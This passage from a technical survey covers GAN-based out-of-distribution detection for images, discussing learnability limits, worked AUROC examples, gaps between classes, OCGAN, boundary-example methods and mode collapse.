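The limit above applies even to a detector with access to both distributions. GAN detectors have access only to the normal one, which makes detection harder. Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when an algorithm that trains only on normal data is guaranteed to approach the best possible detector as its training set grows. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended the analysis from error rates to AUROC.

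If the distributions may overlap, there is no such guarantee. An input of 0.7 in the example could be normal or OOD. The best rule accepts it if OOD inputs are rare and flags it if they are in the majority. Normal training data does not show how common OOD inputs will be, so any rule learned from it is wrong for some mixtures. AUROC does not depend on the mixture, but it does depend on which foreign class appears. One class may overlap the upper end of the normal data and another the lower end, and a ranking that suits one fails on the other.

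Ruling out overlap does not fully solve the problem. Fang and colleagues also proved that, even when classes never overlap, standard fully connected networks can learn to detect every foreign class only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images of a fixed size meet that condition, but there are 256³⁰⁷² possible 32 × 32 colour images, so meeting it helps little in practice. Fang and colleagues conclude that we should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

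Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened the negative result and then found a way around it. They proved that knowing the classes do not overlap is not enough to make OOD detection learnable, even with any decision rule and any number of samples. This disproved a conjecture from the 2022 paper. Any finite set of normal images is consistent with infinitely many normal classes, only some of which include a given test image.

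Detection becomes learnable if a gap of known minimum width τ separates normal inputs from foreign ones. Garov and Chaudhuri's method accepts an input only if no foreign class consistent with the training data could contain it. With this gap, the method accepts any input within τ of a training example and flags the rest. It never misses a foreign input, and its false alarms become rarer as training examples cover more of the normal region.

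The size of the gap between normal and foreign classes depends on how distance is measured. In pixel distance, a 4 can be closer to a 9 than to a 4 in someone else's handwriting. The gap would then be tiny, and covering all normal digits at that spacing would take an enormous training set. Garov and Chaudhuri note that clear gaps are more common in the features of a suitably trained network. Fang and colleagues' positive results for images also concern foreign classes that differ clearly from the normal ones in both content and style. Neither result gives much reason to expect good detection when similar-looking classes are compared pixel by pixel.

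### When the score misses a visible difference

People rarely confuse a clearly written 4 with a 9, and a supervised classifier can separate the two almost perfectly. GAN scores must therefore do badly on MNIST mainly because they fail to capture the differences between digits, not because the digits overlap.

How well a score separates two classes depends on the gap between their average scores relative to the spread within each class. Suppose the scores of normal inputs and of OOD inputs both follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the OOD average is higher by Δ. The difference between a random OOD score and a random normal one then has mean Δ and standard deviation σ√2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

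$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

| Gap Δ, in standard deviations | AUROC | False-alarm rate when catching 95% of OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 0.61 | 90% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 74% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 36% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 9% |

The top row corresponds to ALAD's average on CIFAR-10. The figures are only a guide, because real scores cannot go below zero and often have a long upper tail. Still, they show that the gap has to be large. Even if a foreign class scores one standard deviation higher than normal inputs, catching 95% of it would mean flagging three-quarters of the normal inputs too.

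#### One stroke among 784 pixels

When a foreign image differs from normal ones only in a small detail, summing the reconstruction error over all pixels makes it hard to get a large gap between their scores. Suppose an MNIST detector treats 4s as normal. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1. If the reconstruction of a normal 4 is off by 0.03 per pixel on average, the residual is about 24. Suppose also that this residual varies across 4s with a standard deviation of 8.

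When the detector receives a 9, the generator returns a 4 that matches it everywhere except in the eight pixels of the stroke that closes the top. Each of these pixels is off by about 1, which raises the residual by about 8, or one standard deviation, and the AUROC is 0.76. On those eight pixels alone, a normal 4 would have an error of about 0.24 and the 9 an error of 8, more than 30 times as much. The difference is easy to see in the image, but small errors in the other 776 pixels obscure it in the sum.

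Squaring the errors gives more weight to a few large ones, which would help in this example. But real reconstructions also have large errors on normal images wherever an edge is a pixel out of place. This may be why the squared distance did about as well as the absolute one in ALAD's image tests. Salehi and colleagues point out more generally that two images can be close in pixels but far apart in the features of a trained network.

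The discriminator's features may miss the stroke too, because training doesn't require the discriminator to detect a closed top unless the generator produces 9s.

Vu and colleagues tried to magnify such differences. Their detector, ADAE, uses autoencoders as both generator and discriminator. The image passes through one and then the other, and the score compares the input with the final result:

$$A(x) = \|x - D(G(x))\|_2$$

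The discriminator is trained to rebuild real images well and the generator's images badly. In an example from Vu and colleagues, the generator copied a held-out 0 well, but the discriminator then distorted it, which gave it a high anomaly score. Their method averaged 0.858 on MNIST, against 0.780 for GANomaly. On CIFAR-10 it averaged 0.610 against 0.605, and it scored 0.496 on deer. Magnifying an error helps only if foreign inputs produce more of it than normal ones do, and on CIFAR-10 they produced barely more.

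### What helps, and what it assumes

Look-alike classes need extra information about which differences matter. It can come from class labels, from pretraining or from examples of outliers.

Labels for the normal data let a network learn which details distinguish one class from another. To distinguish a 7 from a 1, for example, it has to use the horizontal bar. Details that separate the known classes may also separate a new class from them. This approach requires several labelled normal classes, so it doesn't work when all the normal data belongs to one class. It may also fail if the foreign class differs in a detail that the classifier didn't need to separate the known classes.

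A network can also be trained on labels generated from the images themselves. *Discriminative-Generative Representation Learning for One-Class Anomaly Detection* (2021) adds such a task to a GAN-based detector, for example recognising how far an image has been rotated. With one CIFAR-10 class as normal, this method beat the best earlier GAN-based detector in the paper's comparison by 6%. The rotation task depends on normal objects having a right way up, and it is meaningless for images that look the same upside down.

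Pretrained features are learned from a large outside collection of images. In *Do We Really Need to Learn Representations from In-domain Data* (2021), a detector built on them had a mean AUROC of 0.938 in the one-class test on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.618 for AnoGAN. Unlike the GAN papers, the paper also reports the AUROC for each pair of normal and foreign class. Some pairs were still below 0.80, so pretraining reduces the problem of similar classes but doesn't remove it. Pretraining also assumes that the outside images resemble the ones the detector will receive. If the outside images include the supposedly foreign classes, as general photograph collections usually include cats and trucks, only the detector's final stage has been trained without those classes.

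Examples of outliers address the problem most directly, because they show the network the other side of the boundary. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) compares several kinds of help on ImageNet-30, a set of 30 object classes, in leave-one-out tests. With volcanoes held out, these were the results:

| Method | What it uses besides normal images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | Nothing | 0.513 |
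| Four methods trained with outliers | A large collection of other photographs | 0.884 to 0.892 |
| CLIP | Pretraining on images with captions, and the names of the normal classes | 0.996 |

CLIP compares the image with phrases such as "a photo of a" followed by each normal class name, and with "a photo of something" for anything else. A volcano doesn't look much like a toaster, a piano or a strawberry, so this shows how much extra information helps when there are many normal classes, but not how well it separates classes that look alike.

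Outliers help less if they are few or of the wrong kind. Song, Sun and colleagues (2023) warn in *SEE-OoD* that a network trained on a small set of outliers tends to overfit to them and do badly on others. They also object to the usual alternative of making artificial outliers from normal data alone, because these may not resemble real foreign inputs when the foreign and normal classes have similar features.

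Song and colleagues use a GAN differently from the detectors discussed so far. Their discriminator is a classifier for the normal classes, and the anomaly score is 1 minus its highest class probability. A confident prediction of 0.95 gives a score of 0.05, and an even split over ten classes gives 0.9. Training lowers the score on normal images and raises it on a few real outliers, while the generator creates new images with high scores to cover parts of the foreign region that the real outliers miss. Song and colleagues tested the method with normal and foreign classes from the same dataset, which they describe as harder than the common test with two separate datasets. It did better than the detectors they compared it with, but it needs labels, real outliers, and rough advance knowledge of what the foreign inputs will look like.

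Closely related classes remain difficult for newer detectors too, as the high error rates on NINCO in the 2025 DisCoPatch experiments show.

### Comparing the score with a supervised classifier

A supervised classifier can show whether a detector confuses a particular pair of classes because they overlap or because its score fails to separate them. The classifier needs labelled images of the foreign class, so it can help diagnose the detector but can't replace it.

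1. Choose one normal class and the foreign class that resembles it, and set aside test images of both.
2. Compute the GAN detector's AUROC on these test images alone, without the other normal classes.
3. Train an ordinary classifier on the remaining images of the two classes, preferably starting from a pretrained network.
4. Compute the classifier's AUROC on the same test images.

If the classifier does well and the GAN score does badly, the images contain a difference that the score misses. The best achievable AUROC on that pair is at least the classifier's, apart from chance variation in the test set. The classifier's results also limit how much the two classes can overlap, because T is at least the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. If the classifier catches 97% of trucks and wrongly flags 4% of cars, T is at least 0.93. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*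 (2020) shows how to make such estimates reliable with a limited number of test images.

Published results for CIFAR-10 deer suggest that GAN scores miss what makes the class distinct. EGBAD and f-AnoGAN do badly on deer, with AUROCs of 0.374 and 0.442. *Anomaly Detection in Images* (2019) adapted pretrained networks to the task with 2,000 images per class and reached an AUROC of 0.99 on the same class. By the formula for overlap, an AUROC of 0.99 requires T to be at least 0.86, so deer are distinct enough to be separated from the other classes.

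If both do badly, overlap is the likely explanation, but the classifier may instead be too small or have had too few examples. Training it on half the images and then on all of them gives some indication. If its AUROC is still rising, the highest achievable AUROC is above the one measured.

A second classifier, given the map of differences between each image and its reconstruction instead of the image itself, can show where the GAN detector loses the information that distinguishes the two classes. If the classifier can separate them, that information survives reconstruction and summing the pixel errors destroys it, so a better way of scoring the map may be enough. If it cannot, the GAN reconstructs foreign inputs as well as normal ones, and no way of adding up the errors will help.

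A perfect supervised classifier does not prove that a better GAN score exists, because the classifier learns from images of both classes and the detector learns only from normal ones. The results on learnability imply that normal images alone may not be enough to show which differences matter. When a classifier separates two classes easily but several GAN scores do not, adding labels, pretrained features or a few outliers is a better use of effort than a longer search or a larger generator.

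## Gaps between classes that the generator fills in

A GAN detector can also miss inputs that lie between two normal classes, such as a shape halfway between a 0 and a 6. This can happen even if the classes are easy to tell apart, because a generator cannot produce both classes without also producing images in between.

### Why the outputs form one piece

A set is connected, roughly speaking, if it is all one piece. The latent vectors of a standard GAN form a connected set because they come from a Gaussian or fill a cube. The generator is continuous, so a tiny change in the latent vector makes only a tiny change in the image. A continuous function always maps a connected set to a connected set. As the latent vector moves in small steps from a point that gives a 0 to a point that gives a 6, the image therefore has to change gradually from one digit to the other.

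Khayatkhoei, Elgammal and Singh (2018), in *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks*, point out that real data often comes in separate pieces. For example, a photograph of a bird probably can't turn smoothly into one of a cat without passing through images that show neither. A generator that covers both classes must therefore make some images that belong to neither. It can make fewer of them by dropping part or all of a class.

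Suppose the data are single numbers, with one normal class near −1 and another near +1, and the generator is

$$G(z) = \tanh(20z), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

This generator looks good if we judge it by its samples. About 94% of its outputs are within 0.1 of −1 or +1. Only about 2% are between −0.5 and 0.5, because those outputs require z to be between −0.027 and 0.027.

An OOD input of 0 has a residual of zero, because the generator reproduces it exactly at z = 0. A normal input of 1.05 has a residual of 0.05, because tanh never exceeds 1. If the normal classes are spread symmetrically around −1 and +1, the generator can't reproduce half of the normal inputs, so they score above zero. The other half score zero, the same as the OOD input. With ties counted as half, the AUROC is 0.25, much worse than chance.

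A steeper generator does not solve this. With tanh(200z), only 0.2% of outputs fall between −0.5 and 0.5, but the residual at 0 is still zero because it measures whether the generator can produce an input, not how often it does. The original generator's probability density is about 50 times higher at 0.99 than at 0. A density score would therefore flag the OOD input easily, but a standard GAN does not provide one.

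Limiting the search to ordinary latent values doesn't help either, because z = 0 is the most ordinary value. A poor search might help, because the generator is almost flat at z = 1, with a slope of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. A plain gradient search that started there would hardly move and would give the OOD input a high score.

### How many outputs fall in the gaps

Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, prove a limit on how rare the in-between images can be. Let D be the distance between two classes, and let L be the generator's maximum steepness, the most its output can change per unit of change in z. If the generator samples both classes equally, its precision α (the share of its outputs that belong to a real class) satisfies

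$$\alpha + \frac{D}{L\sqrt{2\pi}} \exp\left(-\frac{[\Phi^{-1}(\alpha/2)]^2}{2}\right) \le 1$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. When the gap is small compared with L, this means that at least about 0.4 × D/L of the outputs fall in it. In the example, count everything within 0.5 of −1 or +1 as normal. Then D = 1 and L = 20, so at least 2.0% of outputs must land in the gap. The tanh generator puts 2.2% there, which is close to the best possible.

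Tanielian and colleagues extend the result to many classes. If D and L stay fixed while the number of classes grows, the upper limit on precision falls towards zero. In an experiment with points in a plane, precision was close to zero with 25 widely separated classes. Real generators can become steeper as they learn more classes, but Khayatkhoei and colleagues note that the usual methods of stabilising training counteract this. The lower limit on precision with more classes is a reason to expect more trouble in leave-one-out tests than in one-class tests.

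A Wasserstein GAN had a precision of 91.2% on MNIST and 86.3% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. So roughly 9% and 14% of the generated images fell outside the estimated range of real data. Some of these were probably just badly drawn, so the percentages don't only count images that fall in gaps between classes.

A generator can make in-between images rare only by changing its output quickly as z crosses the gap, so a rapid change suggests that an image comes from a gap. Tanielian and colleagues measure this rate of change with the norm of the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of the output with respect to z. They estimate it by adding small random changes to z and measuring how much the image changes. The MNIST images with the highest norms included digits that looked like both a 0 and a 6. Discarding the 20% of images with the highest norms raised precision to 93.3% on MNIST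 and 89.8% on Fashion-MNIST, although the generator then covered slightly less of the real data.

A detector could use the same quantity as an extra score, computed at the latent vector that its search or encoder finds. In the example, the slope is 20 at z = 0 and nearly zero at z = 0.5. The score seems worth trying, but Tanielian and colleagues tested it only on generated images, not on out-of-distribution inputs.

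The discriminator's raw output is another candidate for a detection score, because the optimal discriminator fully rejects any out-of-distribution image that the generator sometimes makes. But a real discriminator has to learn this from few examples. The tanh generator produces about two values in the gap between classes per batch of 100, and the steeper version produces only about one every five batches.

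### OCGAN: making the whole latent space normal

Gaps matter for detection only if foreign inputs fall into them. Being able to draw something between a 0 and a 6 doesn't help a generator reproduce a truck. But some foreign classes lie on a path between normal images, even when there is only one normal class.

In *OCGAN*, Perera, Nallapati and Xiang (2019) trained a denoising autoencoder on images of the digit 8, so that it learned to compress a noisy 8 and rebuild a clean one. When they moved through its latent space from one 8 to another, some of the images along the way looked like a 1. The network also reproduced real 1s, 5s, 6s and 9s well. The survey *One-Class Classification* (2021) summarises their explanation, which is that an autoencoder trained on a varied enough normal class learns general-purpose filters that can represent almost any input.

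OCGAN tries to make every point in the latent space decode to an image of the normal class. It has four parts:

- A denoising autoencoder compresses each image to numbers between −1 and 1, which makes the latent space a cube with known limits.
- A latent discriminator pushes the encoded images to spread evenly through the cube, so that no region goes unused.
- A visual discriminator compares real images with images decoded from random points in the cube, and pushes the decoder to make them look alike.
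- A classifier looks for points that still decode to something else.

OCGAN uses a classifier because random sampling cannot reach every part of a high-dimensional cube. When a model with only the other three parts of OCGAN was trained on 9s, one random point decoded to something more like a 0. The classifier learns to distinguish reconstructions of real images from images decoded at random points. OCGAN starts from random points, takes five gradient steps towards images that the classifier classifies as foreign, and trains the decoder to produce normal images at the resulting points too.

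The anomaly score is the squared reconstruction error. A model trained on 8s should turn a 1 into something like an 8, which gives a large error. The table shows mean AUROCs from one-class tests. Deep SVDD, one of the other detectors, maps normal images into a small sphere and flags any image that lands outside it.

| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising autoencoder | 0.877 | 0.536 |
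| AnoGAN | 0.913 | 0.618 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.948 | 0.648 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.970 | 0.583 |
| OCGAN | 0.975 | 0.657 |

The constraints on the latent space account for only part of OCGAN's lead. Its autoencoder alone already reached 0.957 on MNIST. Adding the latent discriminator raised this to 0.959, the visual discriminator to 0.971 and the classifier to 0.975. Together, these additions cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 4.3% to 2.5%, a useful gain from such a high starting point.

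On CIFAR-10, OCGAN was barely ahead of Deep SVDD overall, even with an extra preprocessing step that subtracted the average image of the class. It did badly on cars (0.531) and trucks (0.554), where Deep SVDD scored 0.659 and 0.731. Perera and colleagues say OCGAN works best when images show a single concept, and that CIFAR-10 is harder because its objects are not aligned and appear in very different settings.

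OCGAN's goal of decoding every latent point to a normal image is also impossible if the normal data consists of separate classes. Its decoder is continuous and its latent cube is connected, so some points must decode to images in between the classes, however long it trains. OCGAN can close gaps within a class if that class's images form a connected set, but it can't close the gaps between classes when the normal data is nine different digits.

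### Several generators

Khayatkhoei and colleagues propose using several generators, each of which can cover a separate piece of the data. Another network tries to identify which generator made each image, and the generators are trained to make this easy. If there are too few generators, some still have to span several classes, but if there are too many and all are used equally often, some have to share a class and may leave part of it uncovered. The method therefore also learns how often to use each generator and can phase out unnecessary ones.

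A detector could run its search on every generator and keep the smallest residual. If one generator covered −1.5 to −0.5 and another 0.5 to 1.5, the input at 0 would have a residual of 0.5 instead of zero.

Another option is to draw the latent vectors from a mixture of Gaussians, one for each group of images. This makes in-between images rarer, but the tails of the Gaussians still overlap, so an unrestricted search can find latent vectors between them. In Tanielian and colleagues' comparison, a mixture lowered precision on MNIST from 91.2% to 89.0% but raised it on Fashion-MNIST from 86.3% to 88.5%. Using multiple generators raised precision on both datasets, to 93.4% and 87.4%. The comparison covered only the quality of generated images, so it is unclear how much either change would improve detection.

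### Boundary distortion

Generators can fill in the gaps between classes, but they tend to produce too little variety at a class's outer edges. *A Classification-Based Study of Covariate Shift in GAN Distributions* (Santurkar, Schmidt and Madry, 2017) calls this boundary distortion. They trained a GAN on a 75-dimensional Gaussian that varied equally in every direction. The generated data varied much less in some directions than in others, so it missed much of the variety at the edges.

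A detector can raise false alarms when its generator covers too little of the normal data. Suppose normal data has a standard deviation of 1 in each of two directions, but the generator outputs (z₁, 0.1 × z₂), with each latent number limited to the range −3 to 3. The nearest output to a normal input at (0, 2) is (0, 0.3), which gives a residual of 1.7. About 5% of normal inputs are at least 2 from zero in the second direction.

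Santurkar and colleagues then looked for the same problem in photographs of faces. They trained one GAN on smiling faces and another on faces without a smile, then used the generated images to train a classifier. They tested the classifier on real photographs, where guessing would give 50% accuracy. They did this with five types of GAN and two classifiers, a linear model and a 32-layer network.

| Training images | Accuracy, linear model | Accuracy, deep network |
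|---|---|---|
| 156,160 real | 85.6% | 92.4% |
| About 610 real | 82.4% | 82.1% |
| About 150 real | 76.2% | 71.2% |
| Wasserstein GAN | 83.4% | 65.3% |
| DCGAN | 77.1% | 63.3% |
| ALI | 80.1% | 55.8% |
| BEGAN | 69.5% | 64.1% |
| Improved GAN | 70.2% | 61.6% |

Images from every GAN were less useful for the deep network than about 150 real photographs. Generating ten times as many images for the linear model made almost no difference for four of the five GANs. A classifier trained on real faces agreed with the intended labels of at least 93% of the generated images, so most showed the right expression.

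Santurkar and colleagues conclude that the generated images lack variety. I expect this is only part of the reason. Because each expression had its own GAN, a classifier could have learned to recognise traces left by the two generators instead of the smile. This would also explain why the linear model separated the DCGAN images perfectly in training but reached only 85.7% accuracy on the real training photographs.

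### Generating examples on the boundary

Some methods train the generator to produce examples just outside the normal data instead of copying it, and train another network to reject those examples. This is a reasonable response to Goodfellow's objection that a discriminator recognises only what resembles the generator's output.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, train a GAN together with a classifier for the normal classes. They add this term to the generator's usual loss:

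$$\beta \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_G}\left[\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, P(y|x))\right]$$

P(y|x) is the classifier's prediction, and U gives every class the same probability. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is zero when the classifier also gives every class the same probability. With two classes, a prediction of 0.9 and 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.51. The KL term pushes the generator towards images that the classifier cannot confidently assign to a class, while the ordinary GAN loss keeps them close to real data. The classifier learns to spread its probability evenly across the classes for these images, and the detector flags any input whose highest class probability is low.

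With CIFAR-10 as normal and a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images, an ordinary classifier caught 14.0% of images from LSUN, a set of scene photographs. Training on SVHN as outliers let it catch 99.8% of SVHN images but only 10.5% of LSUN. Training on generated boundary images raised the LSUN figure to 39.1%. With SVHN as normal, the generated images raised the LSUN figure from 46.3% to 98.9%. Lee and colleagues tuned the method on 1,000 images from each OOD dataset, so it did rely on some OOD examples.

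#### Do the examples surround the data?

Lee and colleagues illustrated the method with two clusters of points in a plane, and the generated points followed the edges of both. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) object in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* that the classifier in this illustration had already been trained on OOD points. It could therefore guide the generator towards such points, although the generator was supposed to find them itself.

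Vernekar and colleagues repeated the experiment with two clusters but without the pretrained classifier. Even after much tuning, the generated points covered only part of the boundary and were too similar to each other to improve detection. The loss rewards points where the classifier is unsure, but it does not require them to cover the whole boundary. If a GAN can't surround two clusters in a plane, it will probably do worse with images, because the number of points needed grows exponentially with dimension. Placing ten points along each direction of a boundary takes 10 points for one side of a square, 100 for one face of a cube, and 10⁷⁸³ for one face of a 784-dimensional cube, which has one dimension for each pixel in an MNIST image.

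They also found that the classifier was still very confident about many points far from the clusters, even when they placed OOD points all around the clusters by hand. The classifier was a ReLU network, whose class scores eventually change linearly as an input moves away from the data. For example, if one score grows as 2t and the other as t, the first class has a probability of 0.73 at t = 1 and 0.99995 at t = 10. Adding a "reject" class for OOD points fixed this in their experiment. Pixel values are limited, so inputs cannot move away indefinitely, but the same problem can occur within a limited range.

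A follow-up, *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019), makes boundary points by shifting the training examples, partly away from the surface on which the data lies. Every training example contributes points, so they are less likely to leave a whole side of the data uncovered.

#### Fence GAN

Ngo, Winarto and colleagues (2019), in *Fence GAN*, build the goal of surrounding the data into the generator's loss:

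$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log|\alpha - D(G(z_i))| + \beta\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \|G(z_i) - \mu\|\right)^{-1}$$

The left-hand part rewards images to which the discriminator gives a chosen value α, such as 0.1 on MNIST. The other part spreads the images out by pushing them away from their average, μ. The discriminator's output is used directly as the score, and low values are treated as suspicious. In leave-one-out tests on MNIST, Fence GAN had the highest AUPRC for nine of the ten digits and did well on the difficult digits 1, 7 and 9.

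The method depends heavily on its settings. In a two-dimensional example with poor settings, the generated points clustered in one small region, and the discriminator classified most of the plane as normal.

Pushing generated images away from a single average is also a poor way to surround several classes with boundary points. In the earlier example with classes near −1 and +1, the boundary points are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and their average is 0. If the generator produces all four points equally, their mean distance from the average is 1, and the spreading term is β. If it produces only −1.5 and 1.5 equally, the mean distance is 1.5 and the term falls to 0.67β. The loss therefore favours a generator that produces no points in the gap between the classes.

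#### TailGAN and OMASGAN

Dionelis, Yaghoobi and Tsaftaris (2021), in *Tail of Distribution GAN (TailGAN)*, replace the single average with a comparison between pairs. Their loss penalises two latent vectors that are far apart but produce similar images, so the generator can spread out without moving away from a common centre. TailGAN first trains a GAN that can estimate probability density, then trains a second generator to make images that have low density but lie close to a training example.

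On baggage X-rays, the average distance from TailGAN's generated boundary was 2.3 times as large for abnormal images as for normal ones. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and CIFAR-100 as the abnormal data, it was 2.4 times as large. These ratios are encouraging, but averages don't show how much the scores of normal and abnormal images overlap.

*OMASGAN* (2021), by the same three researchers, does not need a density estimate. It works in four steps:

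1. Train an ordinary GAN on the normal data.
2. Train a boundary generator to make images that differ from the GAN's distribution but stay close to its individual samples, with the same pairwise penalty to spread them out.
3. Retrain the original generator to stay away from these boundary images.
4. Train a new discriminator to separate normal images, real and generated, from boundary images.

The anomaly score combines the new discriminator's output with a measure of how far the input is from the retrained generator's distribution.

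In leave-one-out tests, OMASGAN had a mean AUROC of 0.85 on MNIST and 0.71 on CIFAR-10. Dionelis and colleagues report gains of at least 0.24 on MNIST and 0.07 on CIFAR-10 over the detectors they compared it with. On MNIST, these were EGBAD, AnoGAN, GANomaly, TailGAN, a variational autoencoder and an earlier boundary method of their own. The CIFAR-10 comparison used Fence GAN and ADAE instead of TailGAN.

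OMASGAN's gain on MNIST depends a lot on which methods it was compared with. The gain implies that the best of them scored about 0.61, whereas Vu and colleagues reported 0.78 for GANomaly. Dionelis and colleagues reran GANomaly without letting batch normalisation use statistics from the test images, which is fairer and may explain much of the difference. But they left ADAE out of the MNIST comparison, and its published average there was 0.858, about the same as OMASGAN's.

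The comparison between stages of OMASGAN is better evidence because it starts from the same GAN. On MNIST, the original GAN scored 0.59, retraining raised this to 0.71, and the new discriminator raised it to 0.84. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 0.57, 0.64 and 0.71. Different random seeds changed the CIFAR-10 result by about 0.05, so the total gain of 0.14 is fairly convincing, though the gain from each step alone is less convincing.

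Boundary images can therefore help even if they don't completely surround the data. Dionelis and colleagues show OMASGAN's boundary points only for synthetic data, so how much of the boundary it covers on real images is unknown. The 2020 review *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection* raises the same concern as Song and colleagues, that generated examples may not resemble real anomalies. It adds that unstable GAN training can also make the results unstable.

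### Testing a detector on in-between images

A detector's own generator can supply images to test whether the detector misses inputs in the gaps between classes. The test needs labels for at least two normal classes, but no OOD data.

1. Find latent vectors for a few hundred images from each of two classes, and keep those that reproduce their images well.
2. Pair vectors from different classes and generate images at evenly spaced points between them. With a Gaussian latent space, rescale each point to a typical length. The midpoint of two random vectors of 100 numbers has a length of only about 7, below the usual range of 8 to 12.
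3. Use a classifier to find where the image changes from one class to the other, then generate more images around that point.
4. Have a person pick out the images that belong to no normal class, since a path from one digit to another may pass through a perfectly good third digit.
5. Score these images as if they were new inputs, without giving the detector their latent vectors, and compare the scores with those of images generated at the two ends of each path.

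The third step matters because a gap can be very narrow in latent space. On a path from z = −0.5 to z = 0.5 in the tanh example, the outputs between −0.5 and 0.5 come from only about 5% of the path. Ten evenly spaced points, including the two ends, would all fall outside that part.

The comparison should use generated images at the ends of the path, because the in-between images might score lower than real photographs just for being generated. An AUROC near 0.5 against the end images means the detector cannot detect the gap. Computing the AUROC separately for the residual, the discriminator's raw output and the Jacobian norm shows whether any of them can. If the raw output or the Jacobian norm separates the images well, adding it to the score may be enough, without retraining the generator.

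## Mode collapse: normal inputs the generator never learned to make

Besides making images it shouldn't in the gaps between classes, a generator can fail to make some kinds of normal input. The detector then has nothing close to compare those inputs with, so it raises false alarms.

This failure is called mode collapse because a "mode" is a region where the data is concentrated, such as the digit 7 in MNIST. In *Black-Box Diagnosis and Calibration on GAN Intra-Mode Collapse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2021) distinguish inter-mode collapse, where a class never appears in the output, from intra-mode collapse, where a class appears with too little variety, such as a digit in only a few writing styles. Boundary distortion is a mild case of too little variety.

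Suppose a GAN trains on X-rays of harmless bags. If it never generates an umbrella, every umbrella gets a high residual. If it generates only short folding umbrellas, the detector flags the long ones.

### How a class goes missing

Real images enter the GAN objective only through log D(x), which does not depend on the generator. The generator's loss therefore has no term that penalizes it for failing to produce anything like a particular training image. An autoencoder's loss, by contrast, includes the reconstruction error of every training image.

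The objective does penalise a dropped class indirectly, but the penalty is small if the class is rare. Suppose the generator drops a class that makes up a share w of the data, and produces everything else in the right proportions. Its loss is then above the minimum by

$$2 \cdot \mathrm{JSD} = w \log 2 + (1-w)\log\frac{1-w}{1-w/2} - \log(1-w/2)$$

| Share of the dropped class | Extra loss |
|---|---|
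| 50% | 0.43 |
| 10% | 0.072 |
| 1% | 0.0070 |
| 0.1% | 0.0007 |

The largest possible value is 1.39, so dropping a class that makes up 1% of the data raises it by only half a percent of that maximum. Maximum-likelihood training rules out dropping the class, because it maximizes the average of log p_G(x) over the training images, and that average is minus infinity if p_G is zero for even one of them.

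Training with gradients makes it harder for the generator to recover a dropped class, such as umbrellas. The optimal discriminator outputs 1 on images from that class, so a generator that produced one good umbrella would get a large reward. But the gradient only measures how small changes to the generator's current images would affect the loss. If none of those images is close to an umbrella, no small change will produce one.

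Rare classes also give the discriminator little to learn from. If a class makes up 1% of the training data, 53% of 64-image batches contain no example of it. In *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data*, Rangwani (2024) evaluated several GAN variants on long-tailed datasets, where a few classes are common and many are rare. The variants either collapsed or missed classes. Balanced data doesn't guarantee variety either. Wu and colleagues point out that GAN training is unstable enough to lose it anyway.

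### How a class loses its variety

For any fixed discriminator, the generator's best response is to produce only the image that the discriminator rates as most real. The discriminator then learns to reject that image, and the generator moves on to another. Ideally this cycle settles down, because D\* gives lower scores to images the generator makes too often. In practice the cycle can continue throughout training, with the generator always producing a narrow range of images.

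A standard discriminator also scores each image separately, so it can't detect when many latent vectors in a batch produce the same convincing 7. It can only learn over many batches that this 7 appears too often.

Lin, Huang and Liu (2026), in *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs*, call this "many-to-one collapse" because distant latent vectors produce nearly the same image. They argue that the usual ways of stabilising training don't prevent it, since these methods act mainly on the discriminator and leave the generator free to map large parts of the latent space to similar outputs.

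### The residual and the discriminator can disagree

If the generator never learned to make a class of normal images, such as umbrellas, it can't reconstruct them well, so their residual is high however long the search runs. The feature-matching score is also high, because it compares the umbrella image with a reconstruction that contains no umbrella.

The raw discriminator output gives the opposite result, rating inputs from a class the generator never learned as the most normal. Where p_G is zero and p_data is not, D\* is 1 and the score −log D\* is 0, the lowest possible. Suppose there are ten equally common classes and the generator produces nine of them equally often. On those nine, D\* is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.111), or 0.47, and the score is 0.75, compared with 0 for the missing class.

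With AnoGAN's weights, this disagreement barely affects the score. A covered image with a residual of 0.02 scores 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.093, and a dropped-class image with a residual of 0.5 scores 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.45. The discriminator term lowers the dropped class's score by only 0.075 relative to the covered classes.

A high residual together with an output near 1 doesn't reliably distinguish a dropped class from an OOD input. D\* is undefined on OOD inputs that the generator never makes, so the discriminator can give them an output near 1 too. Real discriminators also memorise their training images, so new umbrella images may not get a high output even if the training ones did.

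If umbrellas are very rare in the output, say one image in 10,000, a good search can still find a close match, so umbrellas cause no false alarms. But the search is harder, because few random starts fall near the small region of latent space that produces umbrellas. Many-to-one collapse probably makes it harder still, because a search stalls where the image barely changes with z.

### One dropped class out of ten

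Suppose the generator has dropped one of ten equally common classes. Images of the nine covered classes have anomaly scores between 0 and 3, and images of the dropped class have scores spread evenly between 8 and 12. OOD inputs score between 4 and 7, higher than the covered classes but lower than the dropped one.

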